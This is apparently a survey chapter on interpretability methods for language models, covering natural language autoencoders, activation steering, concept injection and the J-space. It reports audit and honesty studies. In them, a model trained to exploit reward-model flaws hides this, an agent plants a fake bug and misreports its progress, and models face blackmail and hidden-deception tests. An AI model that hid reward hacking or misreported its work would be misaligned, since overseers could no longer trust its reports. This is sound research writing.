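Training cannot start from plain copies of the target, because a model that has never received a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding writes nonsense about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They truncate texts at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary listing the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

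After that, the two halves train together but in different ways. The reconstructor uses ordinary regression. It receives an explanation, and small adjustments to its weights bring its output closer to the true activation. The verbaliser can't learn this way because it chooses discrete words, and the error doesn't vary smoothly with the choice of word. It uses reinforcement learning instead, which makes outputs more likely when they get a high reward. For each activation, it writes several explanations, and the reward for each is the negative of the reconstruction error. For vectors of length 1, the reward is −2(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine between the original and the reconstruction. An explanation that leads to a cosine of 0.9 gets −0.2 and one that leads to 0.7 gets −0.6, so the verbaliser becomes more likely to write explanations like the first.

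This reward does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. A second training term therefore penalises the verbaliser for moving too far from the style it learned at the start, which helps keep it from drifting into a private code. FVE grows roughly logarithmically with training steps, and the finished NLAs for the Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8.

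### What an FVE of 0.7 leaves out

If activations had a mean of zero, an FVE of 0.7 would mean a typical cosine of 0.85 between the original and the reconstruction, or an angle of about 32 degrees. Real activations share a common component, so the true angle is smaller, but the unexplained 30% of the variance can still contain information a person would want.

Chalnev compared his text descriptions with linear probes on the same activations to test what information the descriptions lose. GPT-5 read each description and used it to answer a yes-or-no question, so guessing would score about 50%.

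| Property | Linear probe | Text description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The descriptions kept the topic but lost much else. The failure on language came largely from training only on English, since a version trained on several languages scored 78.5%. Another test used activations from a target model that had just read a multiplication such as "4 * 7 =". When the answer had two digits, a linear probe always found the first digit in the activation, but the description contained that digit only 52% of the time and never gave the full answer. The descriptions were still specific enough for the reconstructor to pick the right activation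 out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Text can therefore identify an activation quite precisely and still omit information that a simple probe finds easily.

Some parts of an explanation also contribute more to reconstruction than others. The released NLA for Google's Gemma 3 12B usually writes three paragraphs: the first on the kind of document, the second on a phrase from the context, and the third on the final token and what might follow it. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports experiments on this model in which deleting the first two paragraphs did little harm, but deleting the last made the reconstruction error much larger. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained an NLA whose warm start used only that last paragraph. It reached an FVE of 0.67, against 0.70 for the normal recipe. Much of a good score can therefore come from describing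 the current token, which a person could have read in the transcript.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the score doesn't reward some kinds of correct information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and an explanation correctly narrows this down to "left or right". This is informative, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the verbaliser gets no extra reward. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the explanation to help remove the noise, a task made easier by ruling out "up" and "down". On three open models, this kept most of the gain in useful information while the explanations acquired fewer false claims during training.

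NLA explanations often contain false claims, and FVE is a poor measure of how often. When Zhang and Turner had Claude write deliberately false summaries for the warm start, the resulting NLA still reached an FVE of 0.68. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this can happen because a reconstructor needs words that identify an activation, which need not describe what it does. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first gives a clue to how a model gets from Dallas to Austin when asked for the capital. In their view, finding out what an activation does requires changing it and observing the effect.

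Despite these limitations, the explanations can still be useful. Lek and colleagues gave another language model the explanations from four released NLAs, without the source text, and asked it to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. It chose correctly at least 96% of the time.

### Writing through an edited explanation

The reconstructor is needed for training, but it also gives people a way to write to the target. The procedure has five steps:

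1. The verbaliser writes an explanation of an activation h.
2. A person changes some of the words.
3. The reconstructor turns the original and the edited explanation into two activations, ĥ_orig and ĥ_edit.
4. Software subtracts the first from the second, which gives Δ = ĥ_edit − ĥ_orig.
5. While the target runs, software rescales Δ and adds it to the activation at the same layer and position:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

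The last step is ordinary steering, except that the vector comes from an edit instead of sets of examples. The reconstructor works only with directions, so the formula rescales Δ to the size of the target's own activation, and α sets the relative strength.

In a simplified example, an activation has two numbers, the first for "rabbit" and the second for "mouse". The target's activation is (4, 3), which has length 5 and leans towards "rabbit". The verbaliser writes about a rabbit, and the reconstructor turns the text into (1, 0), which also leans towards "rabbit" but loses the "mouse" part. After the person replaces "rabbit" with "mouse", the reconstructor gives (0.28, 0.96). Subtracting the first reconstruction from the second gives (−0.72, 0.96), which has length 1.2, and dividing by that length gives the direction (−0.6, 0.8). With α = 0.5, the software adds 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 times this direction,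 or (−1.5, 2), to the original activation. The new activation is (2.5, 5), which leans towards "mouse".

Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels the errors they share, and adding the difference to the original activation leaves the rest of that activation in place. In the example, the 3 that the reconstructor missed is still part of the final 5. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction would be simpler, but it would discard whatever the explanation failed to capture.

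The method assumes that adding and subtracting activations corresponds to adding and removing meanings. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this for translating activations into text. They built vectors on the pattern "king − man + woman" and gave them to the released verbalisers for four open models. Between 80% and 87% of the explanations named the expected word (here, "queen"), while the subtracted word almost never appeared. The verbalisers had been trained only on single activations, so they might have failed on these combinations. The steering experiments give more direct evidence on whether the same arithmetic works for the reconstructors.

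### From rabbit to mouse, and from reward to penalty

Earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues showed that Claude Haiku 3.5 chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.6, which had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA explanation mentioned a rabbit several times.

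The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, and added the resulting vector only at the line break. When the vector was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common, about equally often. One edited line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit apparently removed the old plan more reliably than it produced a coherent new one.

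The successes may also have a simpler explanation. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may have made that word more likely wherever it fitted, without changing any plan.

The second experiment largely avoids this objection. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but almost always gave an even one when it was included. The model didn't mention the reward, though the NLA explanations did. The researchers edited the explanations so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, averaged the vector over five explanations, and added it at one token, the bracket that closes the reward code. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had less effect. The model still answered with a number every time.

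This is stronger evidence because the edit doesn't contain the new answer. It replaces "reward" with "penalty", and neither word makes odd numbers more likely by itself. For the output to change, later processing has to combine the altered information about the reward with the user's request. So the vector must have changed something the model uses to choose a number.

It is less certain what the edit changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it as the model's belief about which answers earn a reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector may act much like an extra line in the prompt, and that a representation of the instructions would respond to the edit in the same way as a belief. The experiment also can't separate the effect of weakening the idea of a reward from that of adding the idea of a penalty. The user had asked for an odd number, so weakening the idea of a reward could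 have been enough to restore odd answers. An edit that pushed the model away from the user's request would be a harder test. Small changes to the prompt also altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface.

### Writing without reading

The reconstructor has precursors that turn text into vectors but cannot turn vectors into text. The closest is *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025), a hypernetwork, meaning a network whose output configures another network. It takes an instruction such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", together with the target's activations on the user's prompt, and produces a steering vector. It is trained to make the steered target write the desired text, not to reconstruct activations.

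Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on about 16,000 instructions and tested it on 500 new ones. They used a score from 0 to 2 that combines obedience to the instruction, relevance to the user's prompt and fluency. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, HyperSteer scored 0.93, while the best earlier steering method scored 0.63 despite having trained on the test instructions. Putting the instruction in the prompt scored higher than both, at 1.09. HyperSteer's score fell to 0.63 when its hypernetwork received only the instruction, without the target's activations, so a good steering vector seems to depend on what the target is currently processing. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes HyperSteer alongside a newer method, FLAS, which replaces the single added vector with a learned flow that moves activations towards a named concept.

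For plain control, a person may do better with HyperSteer or a well-written prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not try to outperform existing steering methods. An NLA edit instead lets the person start from a description of what the target apparently represents, correct one part of it, and learn from the target's behaviour whether that part mattered. An instruction to HyperSteer specifies what the target should do next but gives no information about its current state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that future reconstructors could learn both tasks and produce steering vectors, or even probes, from any description.

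### What reading alone has achieved

Most practical uses so far involve only the verbaliser. During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the user's mention of vodka did not seem to trigger the Russian reply. The NLA explanations referred to Russian before the model reached that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five conversations, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

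The explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native speaker whose "real" language was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. This is independent evidence for a rather specific guess, though it doesn't prove that the data caused the behaviour. With an activation oracle, someone would have had to think of asking whether the user was a native Russian speaker, and the question would have suggested an answer.

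The second achievement is an audit of a model with a known defect. Marks and colleagues had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the flaws of reward models, the models that score answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford paper listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits.

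According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer and found explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed components for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected those habits.

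A tool that fails in at least 85% of runs is not a safeguard on its own, but agents are cheap enough to run many times, and a correct lead is useful if someone can check it. The comparison calls for caution for two reasons. First, the researchers extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which NLAs supply, though they checked the rules against their own judgement on 22 reports. Second, the verbaliser began as a copy of the defective model, so its weights already contained information from the invented documents. Some of what it wrote about reward models may have come from those weights rather than from the activation. This is not a flaw in the test, since an auditor of a real model would also use a copy, but it still leaves the source of an answer uncertain.

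The advantage depended on what else the agent could use. When it could search only the first batch of training data, it searched for "reward model", found the invented documents almost at once and gained nothing from the NLA. When it could search all the data, it mostly looked in the later batches, which did not contain the documents, and the NLA helped again. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that the agent found in any of these cases.

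Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave verbalisers the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, as Karvonen and colleagues had done with an oracle. For most of the models trained to play Taboo, the verbaliser's description contained the secret word. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model did not have to generate any text.

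### Cost

Training an NLA requires reinforcement learning on two language models at once. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Reading activations also takes a lot of compute. At about 500 tokens per explanation, describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond roughly that length, so someone has to choose which parts of longer transcripts to examine. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders need far less compute and could monitor a model continuously.

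Several findings suggest that NLAs can use less computation. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming …* reports that a small penalty on length during training cut the explanations for an 8-billion-parameter model by about 40%, with a fairly small loss of FVE. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target, with a noticeable loss only for the largest of four models, so a developer may not need to train a new NLA for every version. For steering, *VERS* (2026) describes a method that edits explanations from a single piece of written reasoning, computes one direction from them in advance and adds it at paragraph breaks, so neither half of the NLA has to run while the target writes. However, the NLA in that work rebuilt activations from reasoning much less accurately than activations from web pages and chats.

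### One layer and one position

Each NLA works at a single layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the target model. For the audit, the researchers instead used a layer just before the middle, where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found a component for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained at the two-thirds point mentioned the model's particular habits but never connected them to reward models. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model also doesn't know which layer would show it, and training an NLA for every layer would multiply the compute needed.

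The rhyme experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced the activation at the line break with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding a difference to it, Opus 4.6's continuation did not change. The same replacement consistently made Haiku 3.5 write "mouse". For that model, they had an NLA at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. They suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may have captured it badly.

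A plan spread over several tokens would be hard to change from one position, because attention lets the model use information from all earlier positions. Steering at the line break doesn't change the activations for "carrot" and "grab it", so the model can still use them when it writes the second line.

The same kind of retrieval appeared when Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and later went back to its own result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal component contributes to an output. Components for "ends with 91" were active throughout the original problem, and when the model wrote its answer, it attended more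 strongly to its own earlier result than to the tool's. Editing only the activation at the tool's output would therefore not have changed the source of the answer.

Reading can miss things for the same reason. In a simulated test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers ran the NLA on 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response, and it detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it. Even the explanations for tokens right next to the remark did not mention it.

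## What a language model can report and control of its own internal state

In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 expressed suspicion of a test in writing more often than the NLA detected it, so a model's own words can sometimes reveal what an outside reader misses. Asking a model about itself also requires no second model. But the answer is evidence about the model's internal state only if it depends on that state. For example, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer only because it learnt the phrase in training.

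Researchers look for privileged access, meaning that a model has information about its own internal state that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. If a second model that reads the same conversation can describe the first model's state equally well, the first model's self-report does not demonstrate privileged access.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Nobody can normally check a model's answer to "What are you thinking about?", because nobody knows the right answer. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by planting the answer himself. His method, concept injection, combines steering with a question:

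1. Record the model's activation just before it responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average activation for the same request about other words. The difference is a vector for "bread".
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. On injection trials, add the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. On control trials, add nothing.
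4. Have another language model grade the answers. An injection trial succeeds if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then names the concept correctly. If the model reports a thought on a control trial, that is a false alarm.

A model's overall score is its success rate minus its false-alarm rate, so a model gains nothing by always claiming to detect something. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and the other Claude models did worse.

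In one successful trial, Lindsey injected a vector that represented text in capital letters. The model immediately reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting. The vector had not yet affected the model's text, so the model can't have inferred the answer from what it had already written. The model also called the thought "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that such details may be confabulation, because the experiment verifies only that the model detected the injection and identified the concept.

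The same vectors did not produce more yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, which suggests that injection doesn't simply make the model more likely to say yes. The vector might instead make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect an injected thought would be the easiest way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey tried a prompt that let the model talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18%. When he didn't explain the set-up and asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model was aware of the injection.

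Training and prompting strongly affect whether a model reports an injection. Models that had only learnt to predict text raised too many false alarms to score above zero. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection was strongest when models acted as the assistant persona that later training gives them. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model denied any injection, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in the residual stream that faded in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. A model may therefore answer "no" only because the question failed to elicit information present in its activations.

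Some models also seem to use their earlier states even when the prompt doesn't mention introspection. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he injected the "bread" vector before the forced answer, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting it after the forced answer did not have a similar effect. Whether the model accepted the word thus depended partly on its state before the word appeared.

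### Detecting an injection or detecting an anomaly

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that concept injection tests privileged access, since nothing in the text reveals the injected vector, but they object to the conclusion that models can tell when someone has intervened on their activations. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so we can't tell from the results which of the two a model detects.

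Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but both also labelled gaslight trials as injections. This may have been because the models had only two answers to choose from, so the researchers added a third for manipulation through the text. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers could not test Claude because outsiders can't access its activations, and a more capable model might do better.

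A stricter proposed standard for introspection requires a report to come from a representation that is itself about another representation, such as "my normal state has changed". A simple rule that reports tampering whenever an activation exceeds a certain length could detect many injections without any such representation. The standard matters more for claims about self-awareness than for communication. If the simple rule were dependable, it would still be useful to a person, though it could not identify what had changed.

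Lederman and Mahowald, whom Singh and colleagues cite, argue that models detect an anomaly without being able to identify the injected concept. *Latent Introspection* offers some evidence that models can identify some of what they detect, though not well. When there were nine possible concepts, the model's guesses contained up to 1.05 bits of information about the right one. Perfect identification would take about 3.2 bits, and a general sensitivity to noise would provide none.

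### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Concept injection shows whether a report depends on a planted concept, but not which parts of an ordinary internal state a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues looked for those parts in several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, using the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a result changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Here the input is an activation at layer ℓ and position t, and the result is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one, t′. The lens uses the average of many such tables:

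J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

E stands for the average over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, the researchers compute

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

J_ℓ converts the activation into the form that the last layer uses, and norm rescales it. W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words or parts of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. The logit lens omits J_ℓ, so it works poorly in earlier layers.

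Averaging over contexts separates what a model could say in general from how it uses an activation in one context. Suppose a small push along direction A changes the score for "river" by 3, 2 and 4 in three contexts, while a small push along direction B changes it by 9, −5 and −4. B raises the score more in the first context, but its average effect is 0, while A's is 3. Only A reliably makes the model more likely to say "river".

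Each token has its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so a mixture of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to what a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added in positive amounts. Lens readings are mostly noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, and in the last few they only predict the next token. The experiments below concern the layers in between.

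### Reporting and silent reasoning

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model said "Soccer". They then exchanged the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activation, and the model said "Rugby". The formula for this coordinate swap is

h → h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V holds the two J-lens vectors, c contains the amount of each in h, and σ switches the two amounts. In a toy case where "Soccer" is (1, 0, 0) and "Rugby" is (0, 1, 0), the activation (4, 1, 3) becomes (1, 4, 3). The third number, which belongs to neither sport, stays the same.

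The researchers also used the lens to explain a false report. They injected nothing, but began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected an injected thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant". The lens showed "elephant" at a comma in the prompt, before the answer began. When the researchers injected the vector for "lightning" into the prompt, the model reported lightning instead. The "elephant" answer was wrong about the injection, but it may have reflected something in the activations.

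Swaps can also change steps of reasoning that the model never writes down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must work out that the animal is a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the swaps don't work merely because the "spider" vector already contains some "8", since both kinds of swap should then take effect at the same depth.

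Another representation of "spider" might work just as well in these experiments, so they do not show that the J-space is special. The researchers therefore obtained concept vectors without using the lens, split each into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped the parts separately. The J-space part accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the variance of a typical vector in the naming task, and 10% to 15% in the reasoning task.

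| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: target among the top five answers | Two-step questions: target is the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder contains most of the variance, but it has almost no effect once the researchers prevent it from changing the J-space in later layers (last row).

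Other tasks hardly depend on the J-space. After French was swapped for Spanish in the J-space, a model reading a Spanish passage called the language French and gave "Victor Hugo" as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A model can also break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens, although the count does appear when someone asks for it. Information can therefore guide a model's behaviour without being available for report.

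This could explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one, although it had combined approximate addition with a lookup. If that procedure ran outside the J-space, the model could not report it and could only repeat the method it had learnt from textbooks.

### How much of the state can be put into words

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, after a correction for what random directions would explain. This suggests that a model can report only a small part of its internal state. A reconstructor can recover 60% to 80% of the variance from an NLA explanation. The two results were measured too differently to compare directly, but they are compatible with the idea that an outside reader can describe much that the model itself cannot report.

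However, variance does not measure importance. The lens probably misses some of what a model can report. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words that a person has to connect. It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether early layers lack reportable content or the lens fails to read it there. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

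*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the J-space to the "global workspace" of a theory of consciousness. In this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a workspace that all of them can use. At Anthropic's invitation, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues assessed this comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

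The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They see parallels with the theory in the J-space's limited capacity, its links to many other processes and its role in deliberate reasoning. But the first draft they read did not demonstrate ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers represented each country in proportion to its share of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model, activations switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also thought a capacity of 25 concepts was high, since people can usually hold three or four items in working memory. Many of the 25 were related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time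 across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

The main remaining difference is that brain activity can circulate and sustain itself, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the sequence of layers and the model's rereading of its own text may partly make up for this.

Other commentators were more cautious about the workspace than about the J-lens vectors. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning, but are not convinced that these form one connected system. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but on some of his prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. The worry about "spider" and "8" may therefore apply to some cases in that model.

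### Changing silent reasoning through what a model would say

If models reason with representations of things they could say, then teaching a model what it would say should also change how it reasons when it says nothing. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5 with counterfactual reflection training:

1. They started the model on 10,000 tasks and stopped it partway through each one.
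2. They added a question asking it to reflect, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. The model wrote a reflection with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone. It received no training on the actions themselves.

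In the tests, nobody asked the model to reflect, and it did not do so in writing. One test put it in the position of an agent that had failed to find a software bug, planted a fake one, and now had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (openly admitting the fake) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). In another test, the system prompt contained a hidden instruction to deceive users, and the deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

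Words such as "ethical" and "truth" had become more prominent in the J-space. When the researchers removed the vectors for such words, the trained model's dishonesty score rose back to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. Nearly all the improvement on that test depended on those vectors. The evidence from the deception test is weaker. Removing the vectors raised the trained model's score by 0.18, but it also raised the untrained model's by 0.10, so much of the change may be unrelated to the training.

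Like LatentQA, this method lets people write to a model's internal state using sentences. But it changes the weights, so it is slower than a coordinate swap and harder to undo.

### Deliberate control

A model might also change its own state on request. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange". When they told models to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often, but still more often than when they had not mentioned it.

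Mentioning a concept can bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, so the citrus result may be due to little more than the mention of citrus in the prompt. In a better test, the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither word was in the prompt, so the model had done the calculation without writing it out.

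It is harder to test whether models can control parts of their state that have no name. People can learn to influence a signal from their own brain, even the firing of a single neuron, if they receive a continuous measurement of it. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) adapted this technique, called neurofeedback, to language models. They labelled sentences using a model's own activations and showed them to the model, which learnt to predict the labels of new sentences. It could also, to some extent, write sentences that would receive a given label.

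Singh and colleagues showed that a model can predict labels derived from its activations without privileged access to them. Some of the labels came from a probe for unethical acts, so the model could predict them by judging whether the sentence described one. When the researchers trained the probe on shuffled labels, which gave it a direction unrelated to ethics, the model's accuracy dropped almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. Other labels came from the direction in which the model's activations varied most. A probe that received only the input embeddings predicted these at least as well as the model did. The model may still have used its activations, but its success is not evidence that it did.

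Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) designed a more direct comparison in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They told a model to raise or lower a score and showed it the new score after each sentence it wrote. They used 42 scores, which measured different properties of the model's activations, most with no obvious connection to the text. In control sessions, the model received random scores instead.

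A model could succeed at this by using earlier scores to guess which sentences will do well. It could also consult its own activations when choosing sentences, or change how it processes a given sentence. To separate guessing from self-access, Baldelli and colleagues had other models write the sentences. These models saw the same scores, computed from the first model's activations, but could not access the activations themselves. If self-access helps, the first model should move its scores further than an equally skilled outside model can.

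Writers differ in skill, and some models' scores are easier to move than others. The researchers estimated both effects from the pairs in which one model wrote for another, and used them to predict how far each model should move its own scores:

predicted effect = m + a + b

where m is the average effect, a is the model's skill as a writer, and b is how easily its scores move. Suppose the average is 5 points, a model's skill adds 8, and its scores move 2 points more than average. The prediction is 15, so if the model moves its own scores by 18, the extra 3 points suggest self-access.

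Gemma 4 31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5 27B by 11, on a scale where 100 points cover nearly the whole range of ordinary sentences. The other three models moved theirs by at most one point. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better on itself than predicted, so Gemma's 24-point shift is not evidence that it can access its own internal state.

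This comparison can't detect a model that changes how it processes sentences, because a model could do that no matter who wrote them. In a second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues made each model repeat one fixed sentence for 30 turns, following an earlier study by Aoki and colleagues that had found no reliable control. Because the model can't choose its words, it can change its score only by processing the sentence differently. The researchers measured the gap between a model's scores when it was told to raise them and when it was told to lower them, compared with sessions that used random scores. The gap was largest for Qwen3.5 27B, at 1.8 points, followed by its successor Qwen3.6 27B at 1.1 and Gemma 4 31B at 0.4. It was at most 0.2 for the other seven models.

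Some models can therefore change their activations in response to feedback, but only slightly. Control seems much easier when an instruction names a concept, as in the citrus experiment, than when a model has to discover an unnamed direction from a series of numbers. Models may be able to control mainly what they can put into words. Baldelli and colleagues mention that the J-space might indicate which properties a model can control, but they did not test this.

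## Shared vocabularies built from concept layers and new words

If models can report and control mainly what they can put into words, it matters whether those words mean the same thing to people and models. Sometimes they don't. For example, Mistral 7B produces more harassing text when asked to make a passage "witty". To give people and models a shared vocabulary, researchers have built named concepts into networks during training and added new words to trained models.

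### Named concepts inside the network

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. The first turns the input into a list of values for named concepts, and the second computes the answer from that list alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made such models out of ordinary image networks. They resized one layer so that it held one number per concept, and trained the network on images that came with labels for both the concepts and the answer. In one version, training minimises

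L = L_answer(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where x is the image, g(x) the list of concept values, f the second stage, y the correct answer and cⱼ the correct value of concept j. The setting λ determines how much the concept labels count compared with the answer.

One of their tasks was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, with ten concepts that radiologists use. A simplified version has three concepts and a weighted sum as its second stage:

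grade = 0.6 × joint narrowing + 0.7 × bone spurs + 0.2 × calcification

Suppose the network gives an X-ray the values 2, 2 and 1, so the grade is 2.8. A radiologist reads the values, sees that the supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, and sets that value to 0. The software reruns the second stage, and the grade drops to 1.4.

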